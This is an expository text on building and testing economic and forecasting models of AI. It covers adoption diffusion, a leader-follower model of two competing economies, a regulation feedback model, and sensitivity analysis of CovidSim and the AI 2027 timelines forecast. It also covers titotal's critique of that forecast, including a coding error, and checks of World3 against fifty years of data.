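A modeller can estimate these parameters from the spread of an older technology. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that smartphones took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of users. The values 0.01 and 0.5 reproduce this four-year rise, and so do 0.03 and 0.42, but with the second pair the technology reaches 10 percent a year and a half sooner after its launch. The modeller therefore also needs the launch date to choose between the two pairs.

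For AI, the data could come from repeated surveys of firms, such as the US Census Bureau's, or from suppliers' records of how often customers use their products. Neither source shows how many firms will eventually adopt AI. The table compares a market where every firm eventually adopts it with one where only half do. In the second market, p is 0.02 and q is 0.51, which makes adoption in the early years look similar in both markets.

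| Years after launch | All firms eventually adopt | Half of firms eventually adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 3% |
| 4 | 12% | 11% |
| 6 | 28% | 23% |
| 8 | 53% | 36% |
| 12 | 90% | 48% |

After four years, the two markets differ by less than one percentage point, which is too small for many surveys to detect. A modeller could better estimate the upper limit by asking firms without AI whether they have any use for it.

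The effect of learning is equally hard to see at first. Suppose adoption friction falls as more firms gain experience, by the same rule as in the trade association's model, so that it halves between no adoption and full adoption. If we divide the adoption rate in the Bass equation by this friction, adoption reaches 10 percent less than a month sooner. It then rises from 10 to 50 percent in 3.5 years instead of 4.0, and from 50 to 90 percent in 2.7 instead of 4.3. A forecast based only on early data would therefore underestimate how fast adoption grows later, even if the data were perfect.

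Adding a diffusion process to GATE would change its growth figures considerably. If the 80 percent gain from automating 30 percent of tasks took twelve years to spread instead of three, it would add about 5 percent a year instead of 22. This comparison is rough, because AI would learn more tasks in the meantime, but it shows that GATE's growth of over 20 percent depends on firms using AI almost as soon as it works. None of the three optional frictions tests whether that growth would continue if adoption were slow.

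The effect on investment is less obvious. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a four-year delay lowers the present value of a future gain by only 18 percent, far too little to explain a hundredfold gap. But chips for running AI would lose 76 percent of their computing power if they sat idle for four years while firms prepared to use them. A planner who expected slow adoption would therefore buy those chips later, but might still spend heavily on research.

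### RAND's model of two competing economies

GATE treats the world as one economy. Sytsma models two, a leader and a follower, to find out when an early lead in AI lasts. In both, AI can do all human work, but using it widely takes time and hardware. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, its deployment and their hardware. All gaps are logarithms, so a gap of zero means the two economies are equal. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the equations are:

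- change in quality gap = λ₁·(quality gap) + β·(the smaller of the deployment and hardware gaps)
- change in deployment gap = λ₂·(deployment gap) + γ·(quality gap) − τ·(any excess of the deployment gap over the hardware gap)
- change in hardware gap = λ₃·(hardware gap) + μ·(income gap)

A negative λ makes a gap shrink by itself as the follower copies or catches up. The leader learns from using AI (β), better AI encourages wider use (γ, which Sytsma writes as ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). Because investment follows these fixed rules, a computer can calculate how the gaps change over time without a planner.

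When hardware is plentiful and λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the lead grows if β·γ is larger than λ₁·λ₂, even if the leader's AI doesn't improve itself. Suppose both λs are −0.2 and the leader is 1.5 times ahead in quality and deployment. If β and γ are both 0.1, the lead shrinks to 1.22 times in seven years. If they are both 0.3, it grows to 2.26 times.

A hardware shortage limits the leader's deployment at first but can also protect its lead. Higher income lets the leader build more data centres than the follower can afford, and these allow wider use, more learning and still higher income.

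Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters. The lead eventually closed in only about a fifth of them. In about half the runs, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Extending the head start from 3 to 24 months made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the lead closed. In a linear system like this one, the size of the initial lead doesn't affect whether gaps eventually grow or shrink.

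These proportions reflect the parameter ranges more than the likely future. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, where a positive value means that better AI directly speeds up its own improvement. So 62.5 percent of the draws include such an intelligence explosion from the start. When λ₁ is negative, the largest possible value of λ₁·λ₂ is 0.108, while β·γ averages 0.25 because β and γ are each drawn evenly from 0 to 1. Sytsma says nothing in past experience shows how large β and γ should be. A narrower range for them could have made most leads disappear.

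The range for λ₂ also rests on a loose analogy. It comes from the smartphone figure, which shows how fast a technology spread among people in one country. But λ₂ describes how fast one economy catches up with another, and two countries can both adopt a technology quickly while the gap between them stays the same.

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times the follower's. The strongest option, a package that slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware, prevented a 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of those with one. The 93 percent figure comes from just over 80 simulations. The 12 percent figure is low in large part because the intervention is small, lowering λ₁ by only 0.06. A λ₁ of 0.3, for example, would fall only to 0.24, and the gap would keep growing. The simulations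 therefore give little reason to think that a larger intervention would fail.

The linear equations also make 100-fold gaps easier to reach. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, an endlessly growing gap could become a very large but finite one. The model has no equation for how governments might react politically to a rival that was pulling ahead.

### Capability, public harm and regulation

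A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, built a system dynamics model in 2026 in which government responds to AI. As in other models, greater AI capability leads to further growth in capability. It also causes harm, which angers the public and leads to regulation that slows its growth, forming a balancing loop. Activists speed up the political response, companies lobby against it, and safety research makes AI easier to control.

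The team began by writing causal stories in plain English, checked them against published research, and turned the most important ones into equations. They value the model mainly for making their assumptions explicit. When a simulation gave an implausible result, they reconsidered the model's logic. This is a reasonable way to find mistakes, but plausible results are then no evidence for the model, since the team revised it until the results looked plausible. They did not have time to test how sensitive the results were to the parameters.

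One of their smaller models shows when regulation can stop runaway growth. Two equations reproduce its behaviour:

- change in capability = a × (capability − regulation)
- change in regulation = b × (capability − regulation)

Capability levels off if b is larger than a, because regulation catches up, and grows exponentially if b is smaller. Suppose capability starts at 1, regulation at 0, and a is 0.5 per year. After 20 years, capability is about 5 if b is 0.6 and about 33 if b is 0.4. The speed of the political response, b, matters more here than the starting values. Subtracting regulation from capability makes sense only if both have the same unit, and no one has specified how to convert laws into units of capability.

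The full model avoids this difficulty by putting its variables on a scale from 0 to 1. For capability, 1 means AI that can do everything people can. The meaning of 1 is less clear for public concern. It could mean that everyone is slightly worried or that everyone considers AI the most important issue in politics. Similarly, 0.3 could mean that 30 percent of people are very worried or that everyone is a little worried, and the very worried 30 percent would probably write more letters to politicians.

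The choice of scale can change the result even if modellers agree about the facts. Suppose one modeller defines concern as the share of people who tell a survey they are worried about AI, and assumes that regulation rises by 0.2 × concern each year. Another thinks that small minorities have little influence and uses 0.2 × concern². Starting from no regulation, the time needed to reach a level of 0.5 is:

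| Share of people worried | Years, using concern | Years, using concern squared |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.3 | 27.8 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 3.1 |

The modellers' results are close when almost everyone is worried, but differ by almost 20 years when few people are. Regulation rises with concern in both equations, so a causal diagram would show the same plus sign for each and couldn't distinguish them. Surveys can't show which equation is right, because they measure only concern. A modeller would have to look at how governments responded to different levels of concern about earlier technologies, but governments might respond differently to AI.

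Averaging over time causes a similar problem. The model uses a continuous incident rate instead of individual accidents, which simplifies the equations but removes sudden shocks. Suppose concern fades by 20 percent a month and a government acts only when concern exceeds 0.5. If incidents add 0.05 every month, concern settles at 0.25 and the government never acts. If the same yearly total comes from one accident that adds 0.6, concern peaks at 0.64 and stays above 0.5 for two months, so the government acts.

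The team's main finding is that harm leads to regulation only after many steps, each of which can weaken and delay the pressure to regulate. People must notice the harm, blame AI for it and complain, and politicians must then act despite lobbying. If each of five steps passed on 70 percent of the pressure, only 17 percent would reach the end. The team therefore suggests that even a modest transparency law could matter if it shortened this path. They also note that the public or politicians may overreact at some step, which would make the response stronger than the original harm.

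Forrester's objection to omitting unmeasured factors also applies to leaving public concern out of a model to avoid these choices. A modeller can instead define concern as something countable, such as the share of voters who name AI as a top issue, and run the model with both equations. If regulation arrives in time under one equation and too late under the other, the result depends on an unmeasured assumption about politics.

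## Sensitivity tests on published models

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its parameters or assumptions change. Running one model with two different rules for public concern is a small example. Most published tests change only the parameters, because a computer can do that thousands of times without anyone rewriting an equation. But in several AI models, the choice of equation has shifted the results by years.

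### Changing one parameter or several

Suppose a forecaster thinks that some ability of AI must double another 10 or 20 times before AI can do a certain job, and that each doubling takes 2 or 6 months. The wait is the product of the two numbers:

| | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months each | 20 months | 40 months |
| 6 months each | 60 months | 120 months |

The simplest test starts from one set of values and changes one parameter at a time. Slower doublings add 40 months to the shortest wait, and more doublings add 20. Changing both adds 100 months rather than 60, because the additional doublings are also slow. Modellers call the extra 40 months an interaction, which can't be detected by changing one parameter at a time. The result also depends on the starting values. Switching from slow to fast doublings cuts 80 months from the longest wait, twice what the opposite switch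 adds to the shortest.

Sobol indices, which bear the name of the mathematician Ilya Sobol, avoid the need for a starting point. They divide the variance of the output among the parameters:

first-order index = variance of the average outputs at each value of the parameter ÷ total variance of the output

If the four cases in the table are equally likely, the average wait is 60 months and the variance is 1,400. With 2-month doublings the average wait is 30 months, and with 6-month doublings it is 90. The variance of those two averages is 900, so the doubling time has an index of 900/1,400, or 64 percent. The same calculation gives an index of 29 percent for the number of doublings. The remaining 7 percent comes from the interaction between the two.

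These percentages depend on the input ranges as well as the model. If the forecaster becomes less sure about the number of doublings and uses 5 or 25, the index for the number of doublings rises to 55 percent and the index for the doubling time falls to 31 percent, even though the equation hasn't changed. A high index therefore shows where better measurement would narrow the result most, given what the forecaster now believes.

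When a model has many parameters, nobody can try every combination, so modellers usually use Monte Carlo simulation. A parameter held at a fixed value always gets a sensitivity index of zero in such a test, even if the result depends heavily on it.

### Independent draws

The simplest Monte Carlo simulation draws each parameter separately, as if the parameters were unrelated. Suppose a project has six stages, each equally likely to take 2 or 10 months. If the draws are independent, long and short stages tend to cancel out, and the project has an 11 percent chance of finishing within 20 months. If all six stages depend on the same unknown, such as how hard the problem is, they will be all short or all long, and the chance is 50 percent.

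One method in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the research behind the dates in *AI 2027*, adds up several gaps between today's AI and AI that can replace programmers, such as working on large codebases or without outside feedback. Lifland and Jurkovic sampled the sizes of the gaps with a positive correlation, because if one gap is hard to close, the others probably are too.

Drawing parameters independently can also make the range of results too wide. In the exercise on world population, births of 3 percent a year with deaths of 1.3 percent fit history as well as births of 4 percent with deaths of 2.3 percent. A modeller who draws the two rates independently from those ranges will sometimes combine the lowest birth rate with the highest death rate, or the reverse. The population can then grow by a factor of 1.4 to 3.8 over 50 years, whereas the pairs that fit history all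 give a factor of 2.3.

The small model from METR has a similar problem. It draws the share of research tasks that AI could do in January 2026 independently of how fast that share rises with effective compute, so some runs combine a starting share near one half with the slowest rise. In those runs, if effective compute had grown in 2025 at the model's initial rate, AI would already have been able to do 35 percent of the tasks in January 2025. But Kwa himself says there was very little automation before 2025. Removing such runs would make the model's slowest forecasts less common.

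When two model results are correlated, multiplying their probabilities misstates the chance that both occur. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the article that introduced the group's December model, 17 percent of the simulations have an intelligence explosion at least as steep as the one in the older *AI 2027* model. The figure rises to 35 percent among simulations in which superhuman coding arrives in 2027, partly because the same parameters speed up both stages. Multiplying the chance of a 2027 arrival by 17 percent would therefore give about half the model's actual probability of both.

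### Medians when some runs are infinite

Averages stop being useful once some runs reach a singularity. In the equation dA/dt = k·A^r, with k at 0.5, exponents of 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1 give these values after 20 years:

1,024; 3,325; 22,026; 1,048,576; infinite

The mean is infinite because one run is infinite. Leaving that run out would give a mean of about 269,000 but discard the most important case. The median, 22,026, depends on the order of the runs, so it stays the same however large the largest one is. Similarly, a run in which AI never reaches a milestone has no date to average, but a modeller can still rank it after all the others. Forecasts of this kind therefore give a median and percentiles, and the upper end of a range may read "after 2050".

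The median would be the same if two of the five runs had become infinite, so a modeller should separately report the share that did.

The medians of separate stages don't necessarily add up to the median of their total either. If two independent stages are each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 20 months, each has a median of 3 months, but their total has a median of 21, because at least one stage takes 20 months in five of the nine possible combinations. Adding the median lengths of the gaps in a forecast therefore tends to give too early a date.

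### CovidSim

In 2021, Wouter Edeling and colleagues ran a thorough variance-based test of CovidSim, an epidemic model from Imperial College London. The model simulates individual people who infect one another at home, at school and at work, and the British government relied on it in part when setting its policy in March and April 2020. It had 940 input parameters, many of which played no role in simulating COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial team, the researchers examined 60, then ran a final test on the 19 that seemed to matter.

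Testing every combination of just two values for each of the 19 parameters would take 524,288 runs. The analysis used 3,000 for each scenario. Its method starts with one value of each parameter and adds values where they make the most difference. After each batch of runs, the computer fits a smooth approximation to the results so far, checks where new runs differ most from it, and concentrates on the parameters responsible.

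Three parameters dominated:

- the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, which mattered most at the beginning of the epidemic
- how much social distancing reduces contacts
- the delay before infected people isolate

Three parameters together accounted for about half the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. Two of them describe how people respond to the epidemic rather than the virus.

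Edeling and colleagues measured how much the model amplified uncertainty by comparing the spread of its inputs with the spread of its output, where spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The inputs had an average spread of 19.5 percent. Predicted deaths had a spread of 61 percent in the scenario with stricter controls and 39 percent in the other, so the model amplified the uncertainty by factors of about three and two, respectively.

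The factor of three is less alarming than it sounds, because it partly reflects the number of inputs. A model that only multiplied nine independent inputs, each varying by 19.5 percent, would have an output that varied by 63 percent. The more useful finding is that the range was wide and lopsided. Imperial's report had given a single figure of 8,700 deaths for the stricter scenario. The average in the new test was almost twice that, and a few runs gave five or six times as many.

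Even these ranges did not match the recorded deaths well in either scenario, because the simulated epidemic started too slowly. Imperial's report had not claimed to predict deaths in the coming months, and its main message was that Britain would need several measures at once. But the mismatch shows the limit of varying only the parameters while keeping the equations and the policy scenario fixed. Edeling and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the equations and the scenario mattered as well.

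### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Their simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons, starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability and assuming that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

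Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether later doublings would take as long as earlier ones. Lifland gave a 45 percent probability to every doubling taking the same time, 45 percent to each taking 10 percent less time than the one before, and 10 percent to each taking 10 percent more. Jurkovic gave these cases 50, 40 and 10 percent.

If each doubling takes 10 percent less time, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

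Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 10 work-years. At 2,000 hours a year, that is 80,000 times as long as 15 minutes, or 16.3 doublings. The formula gives 37 months for these doublings, compared with 73 months if every doubling takes the same time.

As n increases, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. We can see this more directly by writing the horizon as a function of the time t in months:

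horizon = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58)

This is the solution of the equation dA/dt = k·A^r with an exponent of about 1.15, so it has the same kind of singularity. For any date after month 45 the formula gives a complex number, which has no meaning as a length of time. That does not make the curve useless, because the simulation stops when the horizon reaches the required level. But it strongly affects how the result responds to the other inputs:

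| Change | Months if each doubling takes 10% less time | Months if doublings are constant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 73 |
| Start from 15 nanoseconds | 45 | 234 |
| Require a horizon of 1 work-month | 28 | 42 |
| Require a horizon of 1,200 work-years | 41 | 104 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 21 | 41 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 | 147 |

Nobody can do any task in 15 nanoseconds, so an AI system with that time horizon would have no measurable ability. Its horizon would be 60 billion times shorter than Claude's, yet on the curve with shrinking doubling times, it would become a superhuman coder only eight months later than a system starting from Claude's horizon. With constant doubling times, the delay would be more than 13 years.

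The required horizon also has surprisingly little effect on the date under the shrinking curve. Varying it across Lifland's 80 percent range, from one month to 1,200 years, moves the date by only 13 months. Jurkovic's median requirement was 1.5 months, one-eightieth of Lifland's, but both forecasters got a median date of 2027 from this method.

The 10 percent itself was a fixed number in the April version, so the Monte Carlo simulation never varied it. We can do so with the same formula:

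| Each doubling takes less time by | Date of infinite horizon | Months from 15 minutes to 10 work-years | Months from 15 nanoseconds to 10 work-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Month 90 | 51 | 84 |
| 10% | Month 45 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | Month 30 | 28 | 30 |

Raising the figure from 5 to 15 percent brings the date forward by almost two years. The model's forecast therefore depends heavily on a shape that the forecasters assumed and very little on the present horizon, which was measured, so measuring Claude's abilities more precisely would hardly have improved it.

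The data affect the forecast because the time until the singularity is proportional to the initial doubling time. But METR had found doubling times of about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onwards. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite in month 70 under the first trend and month 35 under the second, so the forecasters had to judge which trend would last.

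The full simulation is less extreme than the shrinking curve alone, because about half of its runs use other curves. When a Reddit user started it from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date stayed in 2026 but the median moved to 2035.

### titotal's critique and the reply

titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the forecast's code and published a long critique in June 2025. titotal objected mainly to the shrinking curve, to which the forecasters had given almost half the probability with little justification. titotal fitted two curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The fits were almost indistinguishable, but one reached an infinite horizon before 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months by then. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by favouring some data points over others. Their dates for a superhuman coder ranged from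 less than a year away to never.

titotal also asked what the shrinking curve would mean near its end. By the formula above, the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. Computing power, data and staff change little in five weeks, and the forecast accounts for AI's help with research elsewhere, so it was unclear to titotal what would cause such a jump.

Running the model backwards revealed another problem. The forecast assumes that AI speeds up research by a factor of 1.1 today and by much more when a superhuman coder arrives. Applied to the past, this rule implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 percent faster.

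The cause was largely a programming error. If the speed-up at the end is 8.5, and x is the fraction of the way there, the two versions are:

- intended: speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × 75ˣ
- in the code: speed-up = 1.1 × 7.73ˣ

The intended rule and the code both gave a speed-up of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, but halfway between, the rule gave 1.87 and the code gave 3.06. At times before the start, x was negative. Going further back, the intended speed-up approached 1, which means no help from AI, but the code's speed-up approached zero, as if researchers could make no progress without AI. A test that varied only the two endpoints could not have found the error, because the code gave the intended values there.

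In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the forecasters accepted this criticism and said that correcting the error moved the median by about nine months. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. With Lifland's parameters, all the corrections together, including a few of the forecasters' own, moved this method's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. The forecasters called the change substantial but normal for such a young field.

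Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. He replaced the fixed 10 percent with a range, and in some runs he kept the doubling time constant for a while before it began to shorten. titotal welcomed the range but saw no reason for the delay.

The forecasters did not concede on the shape of the curve. They now think they should have given faster-than-exponential growth more than 45 percent, for two reasons. A time horizon compares AI with people, so an AI system that outperformed people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which no exponential curve can reach. They also argue that extending the horizon from 1,000 to 2,000 years requires fewer new skills than extending it from one minute to two, because long tasks have more in common with one another.

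The argument from infinite horizons is good evidence that the curve must bend upwards at some point, if AI eventually surpasses people at everything. But it doesn't show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling takes 10 percent less time. A horizon that doubled at a constant rate until 2035 and then shot up would be equally consistent with it. The argument about skills is relevant to the pace, but neither side had measured how much easier successive doublings become.

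They also disagreed about what such a model is good for. titotal thinks people should not base life decisions on a model without strong theoretical or empirical support, and recommends plans that can cope with extreme uncertainty. The forecasters reply that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone, and that a plan for extreme uncertainty has to cover early dates too. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique. Its author had also distrusted the shrinking curve, and gave it a probability of about zero when trying out the code. The forecasters are right that ignoring the question amounts to assuming a late date. However, a date that depends mainly on an assumed shape can show only that 2027 was possible, and does little to show how likely it was.

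### Sensitivity in the newer AI models

The AI Futures Model of December 2025, which replaced the *AI 2027* model, still has a parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. According to METR, changing this parameter can move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's summary of the model also lists the time horizon's present doubling time and the horizon needed to replace a company's programmers as parameters with a large effect.

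The size of the effect depends on the other parameters. With Daniel Kokotajlo's values, replacing the faster-than-exponential trend with an exponential one delays full coding automation by only about five years, to 2034. If the horizon also doubles about every four months, as it had in the latest data, automation arrives in 2030. As in the table of doublings, a shorter doubling time leaves less waiting time for the trend's shape to affect.

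According to Kwa, the time from the automation of coding to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The time horizon has no direct effect on this stage, so a parameter can dominate one output of a model and hardly affect another.

Kwa tested his small model by fixing one parameter at a time, drawing the others at random, and recording the median date at which AI can do 99 percent of research tasks. This is close to a first-order Sobol index, except that it uses medians and shows the direction of each effect. The median date was most sensitive to β, which represents the growing difficulty of improving software, and 1/v, which represents the effective compute that further automation needs.

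Higher values of either β or 1/v delay automation, but with β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median date is still 2034. Kwa finds that dates after 2036 require high values of both. At such a value of 1/v, effective compute would have to grow about 37-fold to raise the share of tasks automated from 50 to 73 percent.

The other parameters had modest effects. Even the relative importance of labour and computing power, which determines how much AI workers help, made little difference. Kwa explains that this is because both inputs grow quickly in the model. If computing power stopped growing, this parameter would probably matter much more.

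A narrow range of dates also reflects which parameters the test holds fixed. Kwa lists the measurement of algorithmic progress as one of the two main uncertainties, but his test fixes the initial growth rate of software efficiency at fivefold a year. Published estimates of that rate include 2.5-fold and tenfold. As a rough check, suppose AI can do a third of the tasks now, 1/v is 2.5, and software and computing power keep growing at constant rates. AI then reaches 99 percent of tasks in 4.1 years if software efficiency grows tenfold a year, 5.2 years if it grows fivefold, and 7.1 years if it grows 2.5-fold, a spread of three years.

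### Structural uncertainty

Structural uncertainty is doubt about which variables and equations belong in a model, rather than about parameter values. The old and new versions of the *AI 2027* model allow a rough comparison of these two kinds of uncertainty, because the same group published both and explained the difference. With Lifland's median parameters, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if successive doublings take less time, and in September 2028 if they don't. The new model predicted December 2031, three to five years later.

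AI Futures Project split the five-year difference from the shrinking curve into four parts:

| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year | Parameters |
| Slower projected growth of computing power and staff | About 1 year | Exogenous inputs |
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years | Mostly equations |
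| Computing power for experiments added as an input to research | About 1 year | Equations |

About three of the five years therefore came mainly from the equations. In the old model, software did not get harder to improve as it advanced, so if AI doubled the speed of research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. The group had not realised that its equations implied this. The old model also left out the computing power needed to run experiments, so it overstated how much extra programmers helped. The faulty speed-up rule added to the error, but the group attributes only half of the difference in speed-ups to it. The group attributes the other half to a deliberate choice that now seems too optimistic.

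Random draws from the old parameter ranges could not have revealed these omissions, because every run used the same equations. The four delays are approximate, and making the changes in a different order might have split the five years differently. But the group also says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

The old forecast was less wrong than this suggests, because Lifland's 80 percent range for the time-horizon method ran from 2025 to 2039, which easily includes the new date. Wide parameter ranges can make up for missing equations, but only by luck. The ranges here reflected uncertainty about horizons and doubling times, and nobody had chosen their width to allow for a missing input.

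To test a model's structure, a modeller has to change it, as Epoch AI did when it added optional frictions to GATE. Running a model backwards, as titotal did, can expose an equation that gives sensible values only for future dates. A modeller can also include rival equations in one simulation and give each a probability, as Lifland and Jurkovic did with their three curves. The Monte Carlo results then reflect the disagreement between the equations, but their median can be misleading.

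We can see why by keeping the other parameters at Lifland's median values. The wait is then 37 months if doublings shorten, 73 if they are constant and 167 if they lengthen. With his original weights of 45, 45 and 10 percent, the median is 73 months. Raising the weight on shortening doublings to 51 percent, a small change of opinion, would cut the median to 37 months. In the real simulation the other parameters vary too, so the median would move less abruptly. But a reader would still learn more from three separate dates and their weights than from one combined median.

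## How past simulations compared with events

To find out whether a model's assumptions are right, we have to compare its results with what happened, because sensitivity tests can't settle the question. We can do this for models of the world economy, which go back more than fifty years, and for some newer forecasts of national economies. Models of AI progress have only a few years of results to check.

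### What a fair test needs

The modeller has to fix the prediction before seeing the outcome. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a 2026 paper on simulated economies, describes how to do this with a past event such as a fuel crisis. The modeller sets the parameters using only data from before the crisis, then predicts outcomes that were not used to set them. Writing down the conditions the prediction depends on also helps, because otherwise a modeller whose prediction fails can always reply that conditions changed. Conditions do sometimes change, for example when a government acts on an epidemic model such as CovidSim and so changes the epidemic.

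A good fit to the past is much weaker evidence, even if the match is perfect. Suppose surveys find that 10, 13, 17, 24 and 36 percent of firms use a tool in five successive years. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable coefficients, can pass exactly through all five points, and it predicts 55 percent for the next year. If the fourth survey had found 26 percent instead of 24, a polynomial of the same degree would still fit perfectly but would predict 35 percent. Even a modeller who doesn't tune any coefficients knows how the past turned out, and will probably discard equations that don't match it before anyone else sees them.

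Testing a prediction also requires comparing it with one from a simple method, such as repeating last year's value, extending a straight line, or using a statistical equation with no economic theory behind it. A model that forecasts economic growth with an average error of 1 percentage point adds nothing if repeating last year's growth gives an average error of 0.9 points.

Finally, the test has to cover a period in which the feedback loops affected the outcome. In the trade association's model, two rival equations for friction gave almost the same adoption in year 3 but very different adoption in year 6. A forecast that was right for the first three years would have supported both equally.

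### World3 and its critics

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) presented twelve scenarios from World3, a model of the whole world from 1900 to 2100. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes World3's two main reinforcing loops. A larger population has more births, and the children become parents after 15 to 30 years. More industrial capital produces more output, part of which pays for further capital. Pollution and limits on farmland and non-renewable resources eventually hold both loops back.

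In the best-known scenario, "business as usual", resources become harder to extract, so industry has to put more of its capital into extraction. That leaves less for farming, health, education and new factories, and output and population fall. A second scenario doubles the initial resources, and pollution causes the collapse instead. A third assumes very rapid technological progress, which makes the decline milder, and a fourth adds a deliberate decision to limit industrial growth and family size. Herrington (2021) compared all four with data in *Update to Limits to Growth* and noted that only the last avoids a decline.

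Many critics attacked the book for claims it did not make. One persistent charge is that it predicted the world would run out of resources by 1990. Herrington points out that the book said growth would stop before 2100 unless the world changed course, and that the turning points in its graphs come after 2000. The modellers presented their runs as scenarios to show how the system behaves, not as predictions of dates.

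Other critics questioned the model itself. In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), the economist William Nordhaus reviewed Forrester's smaller predecessor to World3 and objected that Forrester had not drawn its relationships from empirical studies. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested single links against data in which several influences were changing at once. For instance, a link from living standards to births describes what happens if food and crowding stay the same, but in real countries they change. This was a fair answer to that comparison, but it did not supply the missing measurements. Four decades later, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, still found it hard to check World3's key measures, including non-renewable resources and persistent pollution, against available data.

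Economists also objected that World3 has no prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, which encourages people to look for new deposits, recycle, and use other materials. This is a balancing loop, and leaving it out makes the model more likely to show a collapse. Herrington answers that some scenarios end in decline even though they assume very fast technological progress, and that taxes and prices still don't reflect the full social cost of using up resources. But those scenarios assume fast progress from the start instead of letting scarcity cause it. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, later conceded that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the 1972 business-as-usual scenario assumed.

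*The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) repeats the criticism that such a model has too many variables and parameters to validate. Supporters of the model reply that most runs end in collapse whatever the assumptions. But every run assumes fixed limits, so this is good evidence about how equations with growth, fixed limits and long delays behave, not evidence that the real limits are fixed.

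### Fifty years of data

Graham Turner made the first detailed comparisons, in 2008, 2012 and 2014, and concluded that the world had followed the business-as-usual scenario much more closely than the two others he examined. He used World3's original output from 1972, so nobody could have tuned it to the later data. However, one of the other scenarios assumed a policy change that never happened, so we can learn little about World3's equations from its poor fit.

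Herrington used a 2004 version of the model, which its builders had last calibrated to data for 1990. She compared ten variables with data up to about 2020. She mostly used substitute measures, because no statistics exist for variables like "persistent pollution". For that one she used atmospheric carbon dioxide concentration and plastic production. She considered a value close if it was within 20 percent of the data, and most were.

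But she compared the scenarios only with one another, not with a simple forecast. We can make that comparison for population. According to the United Nations, the world had 5.33 billion people in 1990 and was adding about 90 million a year. Adding 90 million every year after that gives 8.03 billion for 2020, about 3 percent above the actual 7.79 billion. A constant growth rate of 1.7 percent gives a figure 13 percent too high. World3's scenarios were 5 to 11 percent too low, so they were less accurate than the first method but more accurate than the second. Population changes slowly, which makes it easy to predict over thirty years.

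The model did worse on the direction of recent changes. Herrington calculated how far each variable's simulated change over the last five years differed from the real change. A result below −100 percent means the simulated variable moved in the opposite direction to the real one. Food per person and the death rate did so in all four scenarios. Since the scenarios are about when growth turns into decline, these errors matter more than a close match in levels.

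Her count of the closest scenarios shows how little the data separate them:

| Scenario | Variables for which it was among the closest (of 10) |
|---|---|
| Rapid technological progress | 7 |
| Doubled resources | 6 |
| Business as usual | 4 |
| Deliberate limits to growth | 3 |
| None close enough | 2 |

The counts add up to more than ten because several scenarios often tied. The two scenarios with the highest counts hardly differ before 2020, although one later ends in collapse and the other in a moderate decline. In a 2022 update, described in Club of Rome's *What a 50-year-old world model tells us about a way forward today*, Herrington again found a close match "for now" and explained that the scenarios diverge significantly only after 2020. We therefore can't yet tell from the match which scenario the world is following, or whether it is following any.

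Nebel and colleagues took a different approach. They selected 35 parameters and had a computer adjust them, one at a time and over many rounds, to bring the model closer to 50 years of data. Their error measure is the root-mean-square difference between model and data, divided by the average of the data:

| Quantity | Business as usual | Doubled resources | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
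| Industrial output | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Food per person | 1.06 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pollution | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Human welfare | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted total, all eight quantities | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

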